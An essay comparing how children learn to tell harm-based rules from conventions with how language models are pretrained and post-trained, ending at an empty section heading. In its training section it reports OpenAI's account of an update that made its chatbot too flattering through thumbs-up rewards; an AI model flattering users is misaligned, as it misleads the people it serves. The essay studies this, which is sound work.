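# Where the comparison between raising a child and training a language model breaks down: learning which rules are about harm

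## What children know about rules, and how a language model is trained

People draw a moral/conventional distinction between two kinds of rule. Psychologists call hitting another child a moral transgression, which is an act that people judge wrong because it harms someone, treats someone unfairly or violates someone's rights. They call wearing pajamas to school a conventional transgression, which breaks a rule that holds only because a group or an authority has adopted it.

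Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also have to deal with both kinds of rules, but training one differs from raising a child in how the learning happens. A child has felt a punch, made other children cry and fought over toys. A language model learns from text by people who already knew the difference between the two kinds, and later from scores that a person or another model gives its answers. Whether this leaves a gap in what the model ends up knowing or doing is an open question. Answering it requires a fairly exact idea of what children know about rules and of what happens in training.

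### Four questions about hitting and pajamas

Elliot Turiel, a developmental psychologist, devised a test for the distinction in the 1970s, and psychologists still use it and call it the moral/conventional task. An experimenter tells a child a very short story in which, for example, one child hits another, or a child comes to school in pajamas. The experimenter then asks whether the act is wrong, whether it would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it, whether it would be wrong at another school, and why it is wrong.

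Children typically say that hitting and wearing pajamas to school are both wrong. They say hitting would still be wrong if the teacher permitted it, and wrong at another school too, because it hurts. They say pajamas would be fine if the teacher allowed them, and might be fine at another school. When asked why wearing pajamas is wrong at all, they talk about rules, what people expect, or getting into trouble. Turiel calls the answers about whether an act is wrong, whether it would be wrong if permitted, and whether it would be wrong elsewhere "criterion judgments". The judgment that an act stays wrong even if those in charge permit it is called "authority independence". The experimenter classifies a child's judgment as moral if the child says the act is wrong, would stay wrong if permitted, and is wrong elsewhere, and as conventional if the child says it is wrong only here and only while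 the rule stands.

Turiel took these criteria from philosophers who were trying to define morality, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*. R. M. Hare held that moral rules must be universalizable, and Alan Gewirth held that people cannot escape a moral obligation by pointing to local practice. Philosophers never generally agreed on either idea, so the test rests on disputed criteria. "Moral" here describes a type of judgment, whether or not the judgment is correct. Somebody who believes that widows everywhere must not eat fish, whatever the authorities allow, is making a moral judgment in this sense.

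The classification does not depend on how bad the child thinks the act is. Kelly and Stich (2008), in *Two Theories About the Cognitive Architecture Underlying Morality*, cite Judith Smetana, a longtime collaborator of Turiel's, for the view that severity is not a formal criterion. People usually rate moral transgressions as worse, but a child can be shocked by a breach of the dress code and still think that the principal could abolish the code.

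From the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s, psychologists ran this test many times. They used unprovoked hitting, stealing and wrecking someone's property as clear moral cases, and chewing gum in class, talking without raising a hand and calling the teacher by her first name as clear conventional ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the results overwhelmingly supported Turiel, and that most children start responding differently to the two kinds of act at four or a little earlier. Kelly and Stich report the pattern from three and a half, in groups that include Chinese preschoolers, Korean children and Ijo children in Nigeria. *How Do Children Socially Learn from Narrative Fiction* puts the age at three and counts more than 100 studies of preschoolers' moral judgments. Children of that age also act on the difference. *Young Children and Adults Show Differential Arousal to Moral and Conventional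 Transgressions* describes experiments in which three-year-olds protested when a puppet tried to opt out of a moral rule but let it opt out of a conventional one. They enforced moral rules on everybody, but conventional rules only on members of their own group.

This was a surprise because it contradicted the leading theories of moral development. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg, Turiel's teacher, both thought that morality for a young child is a set of rules that adults impose. Kohlberg thought that children between about two and a half and six understand "wrong" as little more than "the sort of thing that gets you punished", and that they separate morality from convention only later. If that were right, a four-year-old should think that hitting and pajamas are both wrong while adults forbid them and both fine once adults stop.

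Turiel kept one part of his teachers' view. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science classes all three men as constructivists, who hold that children work out their moral views from their dealings with other people, rather than being born with them or copying them from their parents. This is probably the more important part for language models. If constructivists are right, a learner that took over adults' verdicts would skip the process by which children reach the distinction, even if it ended up with the same list of forbidden acts.

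The age at which the pattern appears is less certain than the older studies suggest. *No Fair!* (Yucel, Brence and Vaish, 2026) tested 62 American four-year-olds on almost exactly the two acts above. Its moral stories included hitting, pushing and pulling hair, and its conventional stories included wearing pajamas to school. The children rated the moral transgressions as worse. But when the experimenters asked 30 of them whether an act they had called bad would be okay if the teacher said so, the children said "not okay" about 70 percent of the time for the moral acts and about 64 percent of the time for the conventional ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

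Taken alone, this result would suggest that four-year-olds think a teacher has hardly more authority over wearing pajamas than over punching. It comes from one question put to 30 children over a video call, though it matches an earlier finding from the same line of research. Pooled results from several dozen studies, with children of about seven on average, show a moderate difference between moral and conventional rules on authority independence, and the difference grows with age. The distinction is probably emerging at three or four and reliable by the early school years. Some of the trouble may lie with the conventional rules. *Constraints on Conventions* (Dahl and Waltzer, 2019) describes two puzzles for the standard view that people regard conventions as alterable and dependent on authority.

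Yucel and colleagues also found that their four-year-olds thought taking more chalk than another child was about as bad as breaking a convention, even when both children had done equal work to fetch it. They suggest that the harm in unfairness is indirect and hard to see, whereas a child who gets hit is visibly hurt. So the early and robust part of the pattern concerns physical harm. Children may later come to judge unfairness the same way, or they may continue to place it somewhere between harm and breaking a convention.

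### Harm outside the schoolyard

Nearly all the studies in this tradition, even one of imprisoned psychopathic murderers, used the kind of harm that small children commit, such as pulling hair or pushing someone off a swing. In *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007) tested whether the pattern holds for more grown-up kinds of harm. They ran an online survey, which 1,635 adults completed. Each participant read a short scenario, said whether the act was OK, and rated it from 0 ("Not at all bad") to 9 ("Very bad"). The next screen changed one feature, such as the period or whether an authority had forbidden the act, and the participant answered again. There were nine such pairs, and the two scenarios in a pair could appear in either order.

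Six of the pairs tested authority independence. In one, a third-grade teacher spanks a boy who keeps hitting other children, either against the law and her principal's instructions or with the principal's permission. In another, a sergeant threatens and physically abuses elite trainees during mock interrogations, either against Pentagon orders or with his superiors' approval.

| Harmful act | "OK" when not prohibited | "OK" when prohibited |
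|---|---|---|
| Abuse of military trainees | 58% | 9% |
| Hitting | 52% | 14% |
| Spanking a pupil | 44% | 5% |
| Whipping | 22% | 6% |
| Prisoner abuse | 15% | 1% |
| Hair pulling | 14% | 4% |

The two columns would match if people regarded harm as wrong whatever the authorities say, but they differ in every row, by around 40 or 50 percentage points in the top three. Two further pairs tested whether people extend their judgments to other times and places. Many participants accepted the whipping of a drunken sailor 300 years ago but rejected it on a modern cargo ship. Eleven percent said slavery was OK in ancient Greece and Rome, and 7 percent said it was OK in the American South. Kelly and colleagues call this difference dramatic, but four percentage points seems small. The last pair, which involved no harm, tested whether strong feeling alone makes people generalize a rule. It described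 people eating parts of their dead relatives at a funeral. Strong feeling didn't seem to have that effect, since 74 percent accepted the practice in foreign cultures and 56 percent accepted it in Northern California.

A majority still rejected the act in four of the six authority scenarios after an authority had permitted it. Several of the scenarios also give the harm a purpose, such as keeping order in a classroom or preparing soldiers for capture. Turiel and two colleagues wrote in 1991 that the prototypical moral case has no strong conflicting concerns, so a defender of Turiel's view can say that Kelly and colleagues measured how people weigh harm against other concerns. That defense looks weaker for hair pulling and hitting, apparently the two scenarios closest to the schoolyard, because acceptance of those acts also rose with permission. A methodological worry is that the order of the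 two screens made a significant difference in all but three scenarios, which Kelly and colleagues say they don't know how to interpret.

A later study by Daniel Fessler, Clark Barrett and others found similar departures from the usual pattern, and critics have disputed the methods and analysis of both studies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves it open whether Turiel's questions pick out moral judgments. Sackris goes further in *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction* and doubts that moral judgment is a distinct kind of judgment at all. Kelly and Stich defend a theory that people have a set of linked inborn mechanisms for norms. One mechanism picks up whatever rules the community backs with punishment, whether they concern violence, diet or burial. Another stores those rules and motivates people to obey them and to punish those who don't. Such a learner resembles a language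 model in one respect, since it takes its rules from its surroundings and doesn't need to work out what they are for.

### Widows, haircuts and harmless taboos

Richard Shweder and his colleagues challenged the distinction by asking whether people treat rules as conventional when nobody gets hurt. In the 1980s they compared orthodox Hindus who lived around an old temple in Bhubaneswar, India, with Christians and Jews from a middle-class neighborhood in Chicago. Both groups thought it morally wrong for a man to kick a sleeping dog. But the Americans saw nothing wrong with an eldest son having a haircut and eating chicken the day after his father's death, or with a widow eating fish two or three times a week. The Indian participants considered these acts serious transgressions, and their answers to questions much like Turiel's indicated that they saw the rules against them as moral. They regarded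 very few rules as mere convention.

Turiel, Melanie Killen and Charles Helwig replied that the two groups disagreed about the facts. The Indian participants believed that the son's meal would keep his father's soul from salvation, and that eating fish would arouse the widow, lead her to have sex and offend her husband's spirit. If these beliefs were true, both acts would do harm. If Turiel and his colleagues are right, people everywhere think harm is wrong but disagree about what causes it.

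Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist, then designed stories to rule out that reply. In one, a family cooks and eats its dog after a car kills it. Haidt and his colleagues asked participants whether the act hurt anyone, whether someone should stop or punish the person, and whether a foreign country with such a custom would be doing wrong. People in Recife, a poorer city in northern Brazil, moralized such acts more than people in Philadelphia, and participants in the wealthier Brazilian city of Porto Alegre fell in between. Social class made a bigger difference than city, with poorer participants moralizing more in all three places.

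This study's weakness is its choice of questions. Social domain theorists (Turiel and his collaborators) don't count a wish to punish as a sign of moral judgment, since people also punish breaches of convention. Haidt also didn't ask about authority. Renatas Berniūnas and colleagues fixed this in two later studies (2016 and 2020), which asked whether anyone was harmed and included criterion questions close to Turiel's. Participants still gave the moral pattern of answers for many acts they called harmless. Turiel's own team had found something similar in American students, many of whom judged incest wrong everywhere and regardless of the law without appealing to harm, justice or rights. The team chose to keep the word "moral" for the prototypical cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the cross-cultural question as undecided.

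The claim that people treat harmless acts as mere matters of convention therefore looks doubtful for much of the world. The claim that they treat harm as wrong regardless of authority holds up well for children's unprovoked hitting and shoving, but less well for harm that adults inflict for a reason. The comparison between children and language models requires only that a young child comes to see that a teacher can permit pajamas but can't make it all right to hit someone. Adult judgments matter too, because adults wrote most of what a language model learns from, and that text includes the views of many people who think a flogging is fine if the captain orders it.

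### How a language model is trained

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token, which is usually a word or part of a word. Training means adjusting the billions of numbers, called parameters, that determine these probabilities.

In pretraining, the first stage, a program feeds the model passages from web pages, books and computer code. At each point in a passage, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the program calculates a penalty, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next. The penalty is about 0.7 if that probability was 50 percent, and about 4.6 if it was 1 percent. The program then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this process over trillions of tokens.

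This procedure does not treat harm differently from anything else. Suppose the corpus contains the sentences "She hit him and he began to cry" and "She came in pajamas and the teacher sent her home". The model receives the same penalty for a bad prediction of "cry" as for an equally bad prediction of "home". If it learns a difference between the two kinds of rule, that is because people write differently about hurting someone and about breaking a dress code.

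A model that has only been pretrained continues text, so it is not much use as an assistant. Given a question, it may produce three more, since questions often come in lists. The later stages of training, together called post-training, teach it to answer. Developers usually start by training the model to predict sample conversations that show good answers, using the same method as in pretraining.

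The next stage of training uses reward. Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described the standard method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Paid raters ranked several answers to the same request. A second model, the reward model, learned from these rankings to give any answer a numerical score, with higher scores for the kind of answer raters preferred. The language model then wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm changed the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

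A user asks a language model how to hit a classmate without the teachers noticing. One answer gives tips, and another refuses and suggests talking to somebody about the quarrel. The rater prefers the refusal, so similar refusals come to score higher. In the next pair, both answers are harmless and the rater prefers the tidier one, so tidiness comes to score higher too. The rater has very different reasons for the two choices, but the algorithm receives only the score. The training also involves no actual classmate, only one the rater may imagine.

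Human rankings are slow and expensive to collect, so developers have moved much of the judging to models. *Constitutional AI* (2022), by Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, describes an early version. The researchers wrote a short list of principles. A model drafted answers to harmful requests, criticized each draft against a principle, rewrote it, and then trained on the rewritten answers. Next, a model compared pairs of answers against the principles, and its choices replaced human choices as the source of reward for harmlessness, while human raters still judged helpfulness.

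Written principles have since become longer and more central to training. OpenAI publishes a document called the Model Spec on how its models should behave. In late 2024 it also described deliberative alignment, a method that trains models to recall and reason about the company's safety rules before answering. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, much of which explains the reasons behind the rules. Anthropic said that it used the document at several stages of training, and that Claude generated training examples from it and ranked possible answers. Developers also reward models for tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers and code that has to pass tests. No major company publishes its full training process, so outsiders know more about which methods are used than about how much each one is used.

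Pairing these ingredients with a child's experience takes some judgment. A low score fits better beside an adult's correction than beside a child's pain, because it comes from whoever judges the act, while the pain comes from the blow itself. Users' ratings are a borderline case, because they can come from the very person an answer has hurt, while a hired rater's cannot. OpenAI wrote in May 2025, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, that an update which had made its chatbot too flattering included an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. But a thumbs-down can also come from someone who disliked the tone, and a user poorly served by flattery may well press thumbs-up. In the table, "second-hand" means that the model gets other people's written accounts of the experience, and "empty" means that the usual training recipe has no equivalent.

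| Part of a child's experience | Supposed counterpart in pretraining | Supposed counterpart in post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Own pain | Second-hand: descriptions of pain | **Empty** |
| The victim's reaction | Second-hand: stories and reports about people who got hurt | **Empty**, or nearly so (users' ratings) |
| An adult's correction | Second-hand: scoldings, rules and advice addressed to others | Raters' rankings, written principles, verdicts from an AI grader |
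| A quarrel with a peer | Second-hand: quarrels between other people | **Empty** |

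## The view that harm is learned from first-hand experience

Turiel and his collaborators think children learn to tell harm from convention through experiences like their own pain, a victim's tears or a fight over a toy. Their account is called social domain theory because it holds that children build their ideas about morality and convention as separate domains, each from its own kind of experience. Post-training gives a language model little or nothing that corresponds to these experiences of harm, so if the theory is right, the model lacks the kind of experience that teaches children the distinction.

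### From a blow to a judgment

A three-year-old girl wants a truck that a boy is playing with, so she hits him and takes it. He cries. Other children have hit her before and she remembers that it hurt, so she has a good idea of why he is crying. She concludes that hitting him was a bad thing to do to him. The teacher has had no part in this so far. The boy would have cried even if the teacher had allowed hitting, or if they had been at a different preschool.

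The next day the girl comes in her pajamas. Nobody gets hurt, and nothing happens until the teacher tells her that people don't wear pajamas to school. The girl could not have learned this by looking at the pajamas or at the other children, only from the rule itself. If the teacher dropped the rule, there would be no reason to object to the pajamas.

*Social Domain Theory*, an introduction to Turiel's work on a website about moral education, says that acts like hitting have "intrinsic effects" on another person's welfare, whatever the rules are, and that breaches of convention have no such effects. It quotes an interview with a four-year-old girl about two things that had just happened at her preschool. A boy had hit another boy too hard. The girl said there was a rule against hitting hard, but that doing it wouldn't be all right even without the rule, because the other boy could get hurt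 and start to cry. Some children had also been noisy. She said there was a rule about that too, but that the noise would be fine without it.

This account is attractive because it explains a lot with one observation. A child who has noticed that hitting hurts can say why it is wrong, why the teacher's permission makes no difference and why it is wrong at other schools. If the child had only memorized adults' verdicts, they would have to learn each of these things separately, and adults probably don't often tell three-year-olds that a teacher can't make punching acceptable. The account also fits Yucel and colleagues' finding about the chalk, where nobody was visibly hurt.

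### Ninety-eight incidents in preschool

Larry Nucci and Turiel (1976) gave preliminary results from a study of whether the two kinds of breach lead to different experiences in *Social Interactions and the Development of Social Concepts in Pre-School Children*. Pairs of investigators visited ten preschools around Santa Cruz, California, for two 90-minute sessions. One investigator described every incident into a tape recorder and noted on a checklist how people responded. The other asked a child who had seen the incident, among other things, whether the act would be wrong if there were no rule. Later, a judge who did not know the hypothesis classified the incidents from the descriptions. The judge classed an incident as moral if it had led to an injury, a loss, a broken promise or some other injustice, and as conventional if it had upset the social order, as bad manners or jumping rope indoors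 would.

The preliminary results come from four of the schools, where the investigators recorded 48 moral and 50 conventional incidents. They interviewed a child about 46 of these, and the child's view matched the judge's in 43. *Social Interactions and the Development of Social Concepts in Preschool Children* (Nucci and Turiel, 1978), which covers all ten schools, reports a match in 83 percent of cases. That is a much clearer result than Yucel and colleagues found. The questions differed, since Nucci and Turiel asked about a missing rule and Yucel and colleagues asked about a teacher's permission. But Nucci and Turiel's children had also just watched the incident they were discussing, while the others had heard a story over a video call. If children work out what a rule is for by seeing what happens when somebody breaks it, they should do better with incidents they have watched than with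 stories.

Different people also responded to the two kinds of incident. In the first four schools, a child responded to 82.5 percent of moral transgressions, and this child was almost always the victim. Two-thirds of the children's responses were emotional, such as crying or shouting, and a third were physical, such as hitting back. When adults stepped in, they mostly talked about the victim's injury or loss, or got the victim to tell the other child how it felt. Only an adult responded to 46 of the 50 conventional transgressions, usually with a command or a request. In three of the other four, a child copied what an adult had just done.

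Some of this contrast follows from the definitions. If the judge calls an incident moral because somebody got hurt or lost something, there will be a victim to complain, while nobody is harmed when a child jumps rope indoors. Children also seem to have made up an unusually high share of those who responded in the first four schools, since in the full study children and adults responded to moral transgressions equally often. But children hardly ever enforced conventions on each other, and they sorted the incidents much as the judge did, and neither finding follows from the definitions.

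Nucci and Turiel also found that adults responded about as intensely to conventional transgressions as to moral ones. Their observers' ratings of intensity averaged 1.45 for conventional transgressions and 1.42 for moral ones. One teacher was so cross with a boy who had drawn on something with a crayon that she told him he would be scrubbing it off with Ajax after school. The similar ratings count against the rival explanation that children learn to tell the two kinds of rule apart because adults get angrier about hitting.

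Observations like these can show what children could learn from, but not that they do learn from it. *Mothers' Insistence when Prohibiting Infants from Harming Others in Everyday Interactions* (Dahl, 2016) describes an experiment that comes closer to showing this, which Dahl and three colleagues had presented as a conference poster. Preschoolers watched somebody perform an action they had never seen before, and an adult forbade it. For some children the action hurt a puppet, and for others it made a box produce a sound. Those who saw the puppet hurt regarded the action as a moral transgression, while the others regarded it as a breach of convention or as nothing wrong at all. Both groups had seen an adult forbid the action, so the puppet's pain probably made the difference. However, the children were old enough to know already that hurting is bad, so the experiment is better evidence of how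 they classify a new action than of how they first learned that hurting is bad.

### Biting at home

Audun Dahl, a developmental psychologist at Santa Cruz, has also studied younger children, who are still learning which rules are about harm. His observers filmed 26 American families at home for two and a half hours when the child was 14 months old, and most of them again at 19 and 24 months. Every child had an older sibling. The observers recorded 1,861 incidents in which the mother objected to what the child was doing. In 120 of these, or about two every three hours, the child was hitting, biting, kicking or otherwise hurting someone. The victims were siblings in 43 percent of cases, parents in 40 percent and pets in 17 percent. The other incidents involved danger to the child, such as climbing on the furniture, or mess and nuisance, such as spilling food.

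Dahl complicates Turiel's account by pointing out that a child who bites his brother feels no pain himself, whereas a child who touches a hot heater finds out immediately that this was a mistake. The child who bites depends on other people's signals to find out that anything is wrong, and the mothers in the study sent strong signals.

| | Hurting others | Danger to the child | Mess and nuisance |
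|---|---|---|---|
| Mother's commands that were direct ("Don't hit your brother") | 90% | 76% | 73% |
| Mother tried to distract the child | 4% | 11% | 11% |
| Mother gave way or compromised | 3% | 7% | 10% |
| Child complied at once | 59% | 42% | 46% |

Danger doesn't explain why the mothers were stricter about hitting, since coders rated the possible injuries as more serious, on average, when the child was putting itself in danger. Earlier studies by Dahl and his colleagues found that mothers also show more anger about harm to others than about danger or mess. So the equal intensity that Nucci and Turiel found among preschool teachers doesn't seem to extend to mothers of one-year-olds. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Dahl left out breaches of convention, which made up only about 2 percent of the incidents in these homes.

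Children could also learn the distinction from how firmly their mothers enforce each rule. A child whose mother sometimes gives in about spilled food, but almost never about biting, could learn that some rules bend and others don't without thinking about anybody's pain, as Dahl himself mentions. But mothers also explained their rules, and when they gave a reason for stopping a child from hurting someone, they mentioned the harm 63 percent of the time. Dahl thinks it likely that children need several sources that point the same way, including their caregivers' insistence, spoken explanations, their own pain and the distress they see in others. That seems more believable than the girl with the truck working everything out alone. It also means that these observations can't establish whether any one source is necessary, which would take studies of people who grew up without it.

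Children also have to learn that force isn't always wrong. In *When it's okay to hit*, Baxley, Karaduman and colleagues (2022) cite an estimate that about half of one-year-olds' acts of force are unprovoked. Much of the other force young children encounter is wrestling, self-defense and struggles over toys. The researchers told short stories about such acts to preschoolers and adults in Turkey and the United States. In one, a child hits another with a rubber ball while they are playing at throwing balls at each other. What had happened just before the act affected the children's judgments, and the adults' even more. Participants were also more willing to accept the act if they thought the other child felt fine about it. This supports Turiel's view that the victim's reaction is important. A rule against shoving wouldn't distinguish a shove that makes a playmate laugh from one that makes him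 cry, because the movement can be the same.

### Quarrels between equals

In 1932 Piaget proposed that dealings with other children do more for a child's moral reasoning than dealings with adults. When an adult gives an order, the child can obey without understanding it, because the adult is bigger and presumably knows best. But if two children want the same swing, neither has the authority to decide who gets it, and either can walk off and end the game. They have to find an arrangement that both will accept, so each has to pay some attention to what the other wants. On this view, children get the idea of fairness from arguing with equals.

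Piaget got much of his evidence from the way children play games. *Moral Development and Education* recounts how Ben, a ten-year-old, dismissed a rule that a child had made up for marbles because it was outside the rules. Ben didn't need an adult there to have views about what made a rule fair.

Nucci and Turiel took their early results as support for Piaget, since the complaints about moral transgressions came mainly from other children. In their full study, the complaints came equally from children and adults, which weakens this support. Dahl's observations of families weaken it further, since two out of five of the children's victims were parents. A toddler who bites his mother gets the complaint from someone who is both the victim and the authority. Piaget's claim looks stronger for sharing and taking turns, where the parties have to negotiate, than for learning that biting hurts.

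### Raising a model

A model's training corpus contains huge numbers of quarrels, apologies and pieces of advice, but the model takes part in none of them. Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, regard this as a serious defect. They argue that people acquire empathy, trust and reciprocity by taking part in social life, and that watching it from outside is a poor substitute. Their reasoning resembles Turiel's and Piaget's, though they cite neither and don't discuss conventions. They worry mainly that developers add values only after a model has acquired its abilities, so that a cunning prompt or a little further training can remove the values. They would like developers to raise a model somewhat like a child, and propose five changes to the pretraining corpus.

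1. All of the text would reach the model through one first-person narrator. Before the opening of *Moby Dick*, for example, the narrator would mention that he or she is reading *Moby Dick* today.
2. Facts would come as part of the narrator's life. A kind grandfather might explain forestry, and the care that a forest needs, where the model now gets an encyclopedia entry.
3. The narrator would take part in scripted conversations as a student, a friend or a member of a family.
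4. The material would go from simple to complex, where developers now usually shuffle it. The model would meet definitions of honesty first, then historical cases of corruption, and much later the dilemmas of journalists and doctors.
5. The text would express a chosen set of values from the first token onward.

An existing language model would do the rewriting, since no group of people could get through a corpus that large. Aydin and colleagues published the paper as an opinion piece in *Communications of the ACM* in January 2026. It contains no experiments, and they describe it as food for thought. *Formal Raising* (2026) raises the further difficulty that the proposal leaves open how anyone could inspect or check the values a model picks up this way.

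Their sample of a social interaction is an odd choice if the aim is to teach what children learn from each other. A grandfather tells the narrator that people will be kind to you if you are kind to them, and the narrator agrees. The lesson comes from an adult and appeals to self-interest, and nobody in the scene gets hurt. A sample closer to Turiel's account would have the narrator snatch a truck, watch the other child cry and remember how that felt. Such scenes would be easy to produce, so this is a weakness of the example and not necessarily of the plan.

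### Experience or a description of it

A more basic problem is that rewriting a corpus in the first person doesn't give the model first-hand experience. If "She hit him and he began to cry" becomes "I hit him and he began to cry", the model is still only learning to predict the next token. It hasn't hit anybody, and nobody has felt any pain. It would learn the sentence just as readily if "cry" were replaced with "laugh".

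Nobody got to decide what the girl with the truck would find out. On Turiel's account, this is why her experience can teach her that a teacher's permission makes no difference, because the boy cries whatever the teacher thinks about hitting. In a rewritten corpus, however, the writer decides whether the boy cries, and here the writer would be another language model, which has only read about crying. At best, the original text is based on a real fight, and the new version retells it with a different narrator. Rewriting would therefore not change the entries marked "second-hand" or the empty ones in the comparison at the end of the previous section.

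Aydin and colleagues might reply that this doesn't matter. They leave it to philosophers to decide whether their narrator would be a genuine person or a stable simulation, and say that what counts in practice is whether the values take hold. Two recent experiments suggest that the form of the text affects whether they do.

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), supervised by Aydin and two of his earlier co-authors, tested part of the proposal in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. They had a language model write short first-person moral comments based on a written constitution, and inserted them into about 10 percent of the documents in a pretraining corpus. Some models were trained on the comments throughout pretraining and others only at the end. At 3 billion parameters, the first group scored about 14 percentage points higher on the harder questions about the constitution and chose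 the risky option in moral dilemmas about 19 points less often. In trials with a smaller model, third-person comments barely improved how well it followed the constitution. These models are small by current standards, and the experiment didn't test whether they separate harm from convention. The comments are also judgments about a document, with references to articles of the constitution, so they are more like an adult's correction than a child's own experience of a fight over a truck.

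*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that the word "I" explains why models take on beliefs from first-person text. Wu and colleagues trained models on brief reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, written as if by someone with a particular belief about themselves, such as being incapable. The models then favored answers that expressed the same belief, even to quite different kinds of question. Wu and colleagues presented the same sentences in four ways and measured how far the belief spread. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, answers that matched the belief became more common by 22.0 percentage points when the sentences were presented as the model's own replies in a conversation, 16.5 as the thoughts of a man called Sam, 13.8 as entries in the model's own thought record,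 and 11.2 as examples on a therapy worksheet. The order was the same in two other models.

The thought record was written in the first person but had less effect than the report about Sam. Wu and colleagues therefore attribute the effect to the model producing the sentences as its own replies, not to grammatical person. This may also partly explain Minder and colleagues' results, because the improvement in the moral dilemmas depended on post-training with answers in the same style as the comments. If so, a first-person corpus would achieve little unless developers also linked the narrator to the assistant that the model later plays.

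So model raising may turn out to work well for giving an assistant a steadier character. If it does, that would be because of how models learn from text, and would have little to do with the analogy with childhood. Wu and colleagues explicitly make no claim about experience. To be in a situation closer to the girl's, a model would have to act and somebody would have to react, as in experiments with simulated partners.

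Children can also learn a good deal from descriptions once they are old enough. The preschoolers in the puppet experiment learned from pain that no one felt, and those whom Baxley and colleagues interviewed judged a story from drawings in which the victim's face was turned away. But all of these children had been hit at some time, and had presumably minded it. They brought that experience to the story, and it is much less clear that a story could have taught them what being hit is like.

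## The view that distress teaches only a learner built to mind it

A victim's crying shows anyone watching that an act hurts, but it deters only a learner who finds other people's distress unpleasant. A boy who wants to torment his little brother can learn that pinching makes him cry, just as the girl with the truck learned about hitting, by doing it and seeing what happens. The same kind of evidence that put her off hitting encourages him to pinch.

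If that dislike of distress is inborn, more experience with victims wouldn't be enough to teach a language model what children learn. The model could learn very accurately which acts make people cry, but this would be one more fact about people, like which foods make them ill.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue along these lines in *Can't we just train it to act like a human?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that children react to their upbringing as they do because of how human brains work, so a little kindness and a few lectures about the golden rule won't give an AI human morality. They cite the Soviet attempt to create a perfectly selfless New Soviet Man, which they say failed because human nature reasserted itself. The example supports their claim that upbringing can't turn a mind into just anything, but it is weaker evidence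 about AI. The Soviets were trying to suppress motives that people already had, whereas the question about a model is whether training can supply a motive it lacks.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain produces motives, makes a similar point with a chess program. He imagines a loving family taking in a machine that wanders around the house until it finds a chessboard, then plays against itself for ten years. The machine doesn't have a childhood despite living in a family home, because unlike children, it doesn't want to play with others. Byrnes also imagines a system that learns to predict a video of family life and has an internal signal meaning "I am hungry". It would soon learn to ignore the signal, because its own hunger doesn't help it predict what the family will say next. It would presumably learn to ignore a pain signal for the same reason.

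### How a cry could mark an act as wrong

In 1995 the psychologist James Blair proposed how a dislike of distress could become a moral judgment. Some social animals stop attacking when their opponent shows submission, and Blair suggested that people have something similar, which he called the violence inhibition mechanism. According to *Neuro-Cognitive Systems Involved in Morality* (Blair, Marsh and colleagues, 2006), a sad or frightened face was supposed to trigger this mechanism whether or not the observer knew that any violence was going on. The observer would become physically aroused and more attentive, and a threat response in the brainstem would usually make them freeze.

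When the girl hits the boy, his face triggers this reaction while she is still thinking about hitting him. After enough such pairings, the thought of hitting triggers it by itself, much as a bell came to make Pavlov's dogs salivate. She now finds the idea of hitting unpleasant even if nobody is crying.

This account reverses part of Turiel's, in which the girl sees what hitting does and concludes that it is wrong. In Blair's account, she feels bad first and then looks for the cause, and the feeling draws her attention to the boy's tears. When she says that hitting is wrong because it hurts, she is giving a theory about her own reaction, which may be correct.

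Blair and his colleagues think people learn conventions through a separate system that responds to anger. A child avoids talking in class because she expects the teacher to get angry, and the teacher's higher rank makes that prospect worse. If the teacher allows talking, the child no longer expects anger and stops thinking it is wrong to talk. But the teacher's permission doesn't change what she has learned about hitting and crying. Children could therefore give Turiel's pattern of answers without any concept of authority or its limits.

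Two systems may also help explain the survey by Kelly and colleagues, in which permission made adults more willing to accept harm. A forbidden act of harm would trigger both systems, and permission would remove only the expected anger, so objections should weaken without disappearing. That fits the small rise in acceptance of hair pulling better than the very large rise for the abuse of military trainees.

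An experiment Judith Smetana published in 1985 closely matches this account. She described acts with made-up words, so participants could judge them only by their consequences. They treated "dool" as a moral transgression if someone had "done dool" and made another person cry, but as a breach of convention if the teacher had scolded him for it. Like the puppet experiment, this shows how people classify a new act, but not how they come to dislike another person's crying.

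There is also some evidence that distress stops aggression. *Cognitive-Emotional and Inhibitory Deficits as a Window to Moral Decision-Making Difficulties*, a review, cites a finding that a victim's sad face generally made four- to seven-year-olds stop being aggressive. Blair would predict this, but adults have spent years telling children of that age to stop when someone is upset, so the children may be stopping because they learned to.

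The philosopher Shaun Nichols objected that Blair's mechanism would lead people to judge too many things wrong. An earthquake causes great distress, and people think it is bad, but they don't think it did anything wrong. Nichols proposed that moral judgment also requires a body of rules against harming others, with exceptions such as hurting a child for her long-term benefit. Blair and his colleagues replied that people call harm wrong, and not merely bad, when they think someone intended it. They count expected harm as intended, which covers the drunk driver who kills five people. They say that when a parent punishes a child, observers weigh the child's present distress against her future well-being. This reply is reasonable, but it makes moral judgment depend much more on understanding other people's intentions, which a child can't learn from cries alone.

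Blair (2013) later broadened the theory, arguing that norms about victims, norms about disgusting acts and social conventions each depend on a separate emotional learning system. Disgust might explain why some people moralize harmless acts such as eating the family dog. Blair (2017), in *Emotion-based learning systems and the development of morality*, relies on two general kinds of learning, roughly about whether a thing is good or bad and about what an action leads to. He draws much of his evidence from people with psychopathy. In all these versions, a child can learn from a victim's distress only if the child already finds that distress unpleasant.

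### Sympathy and approval

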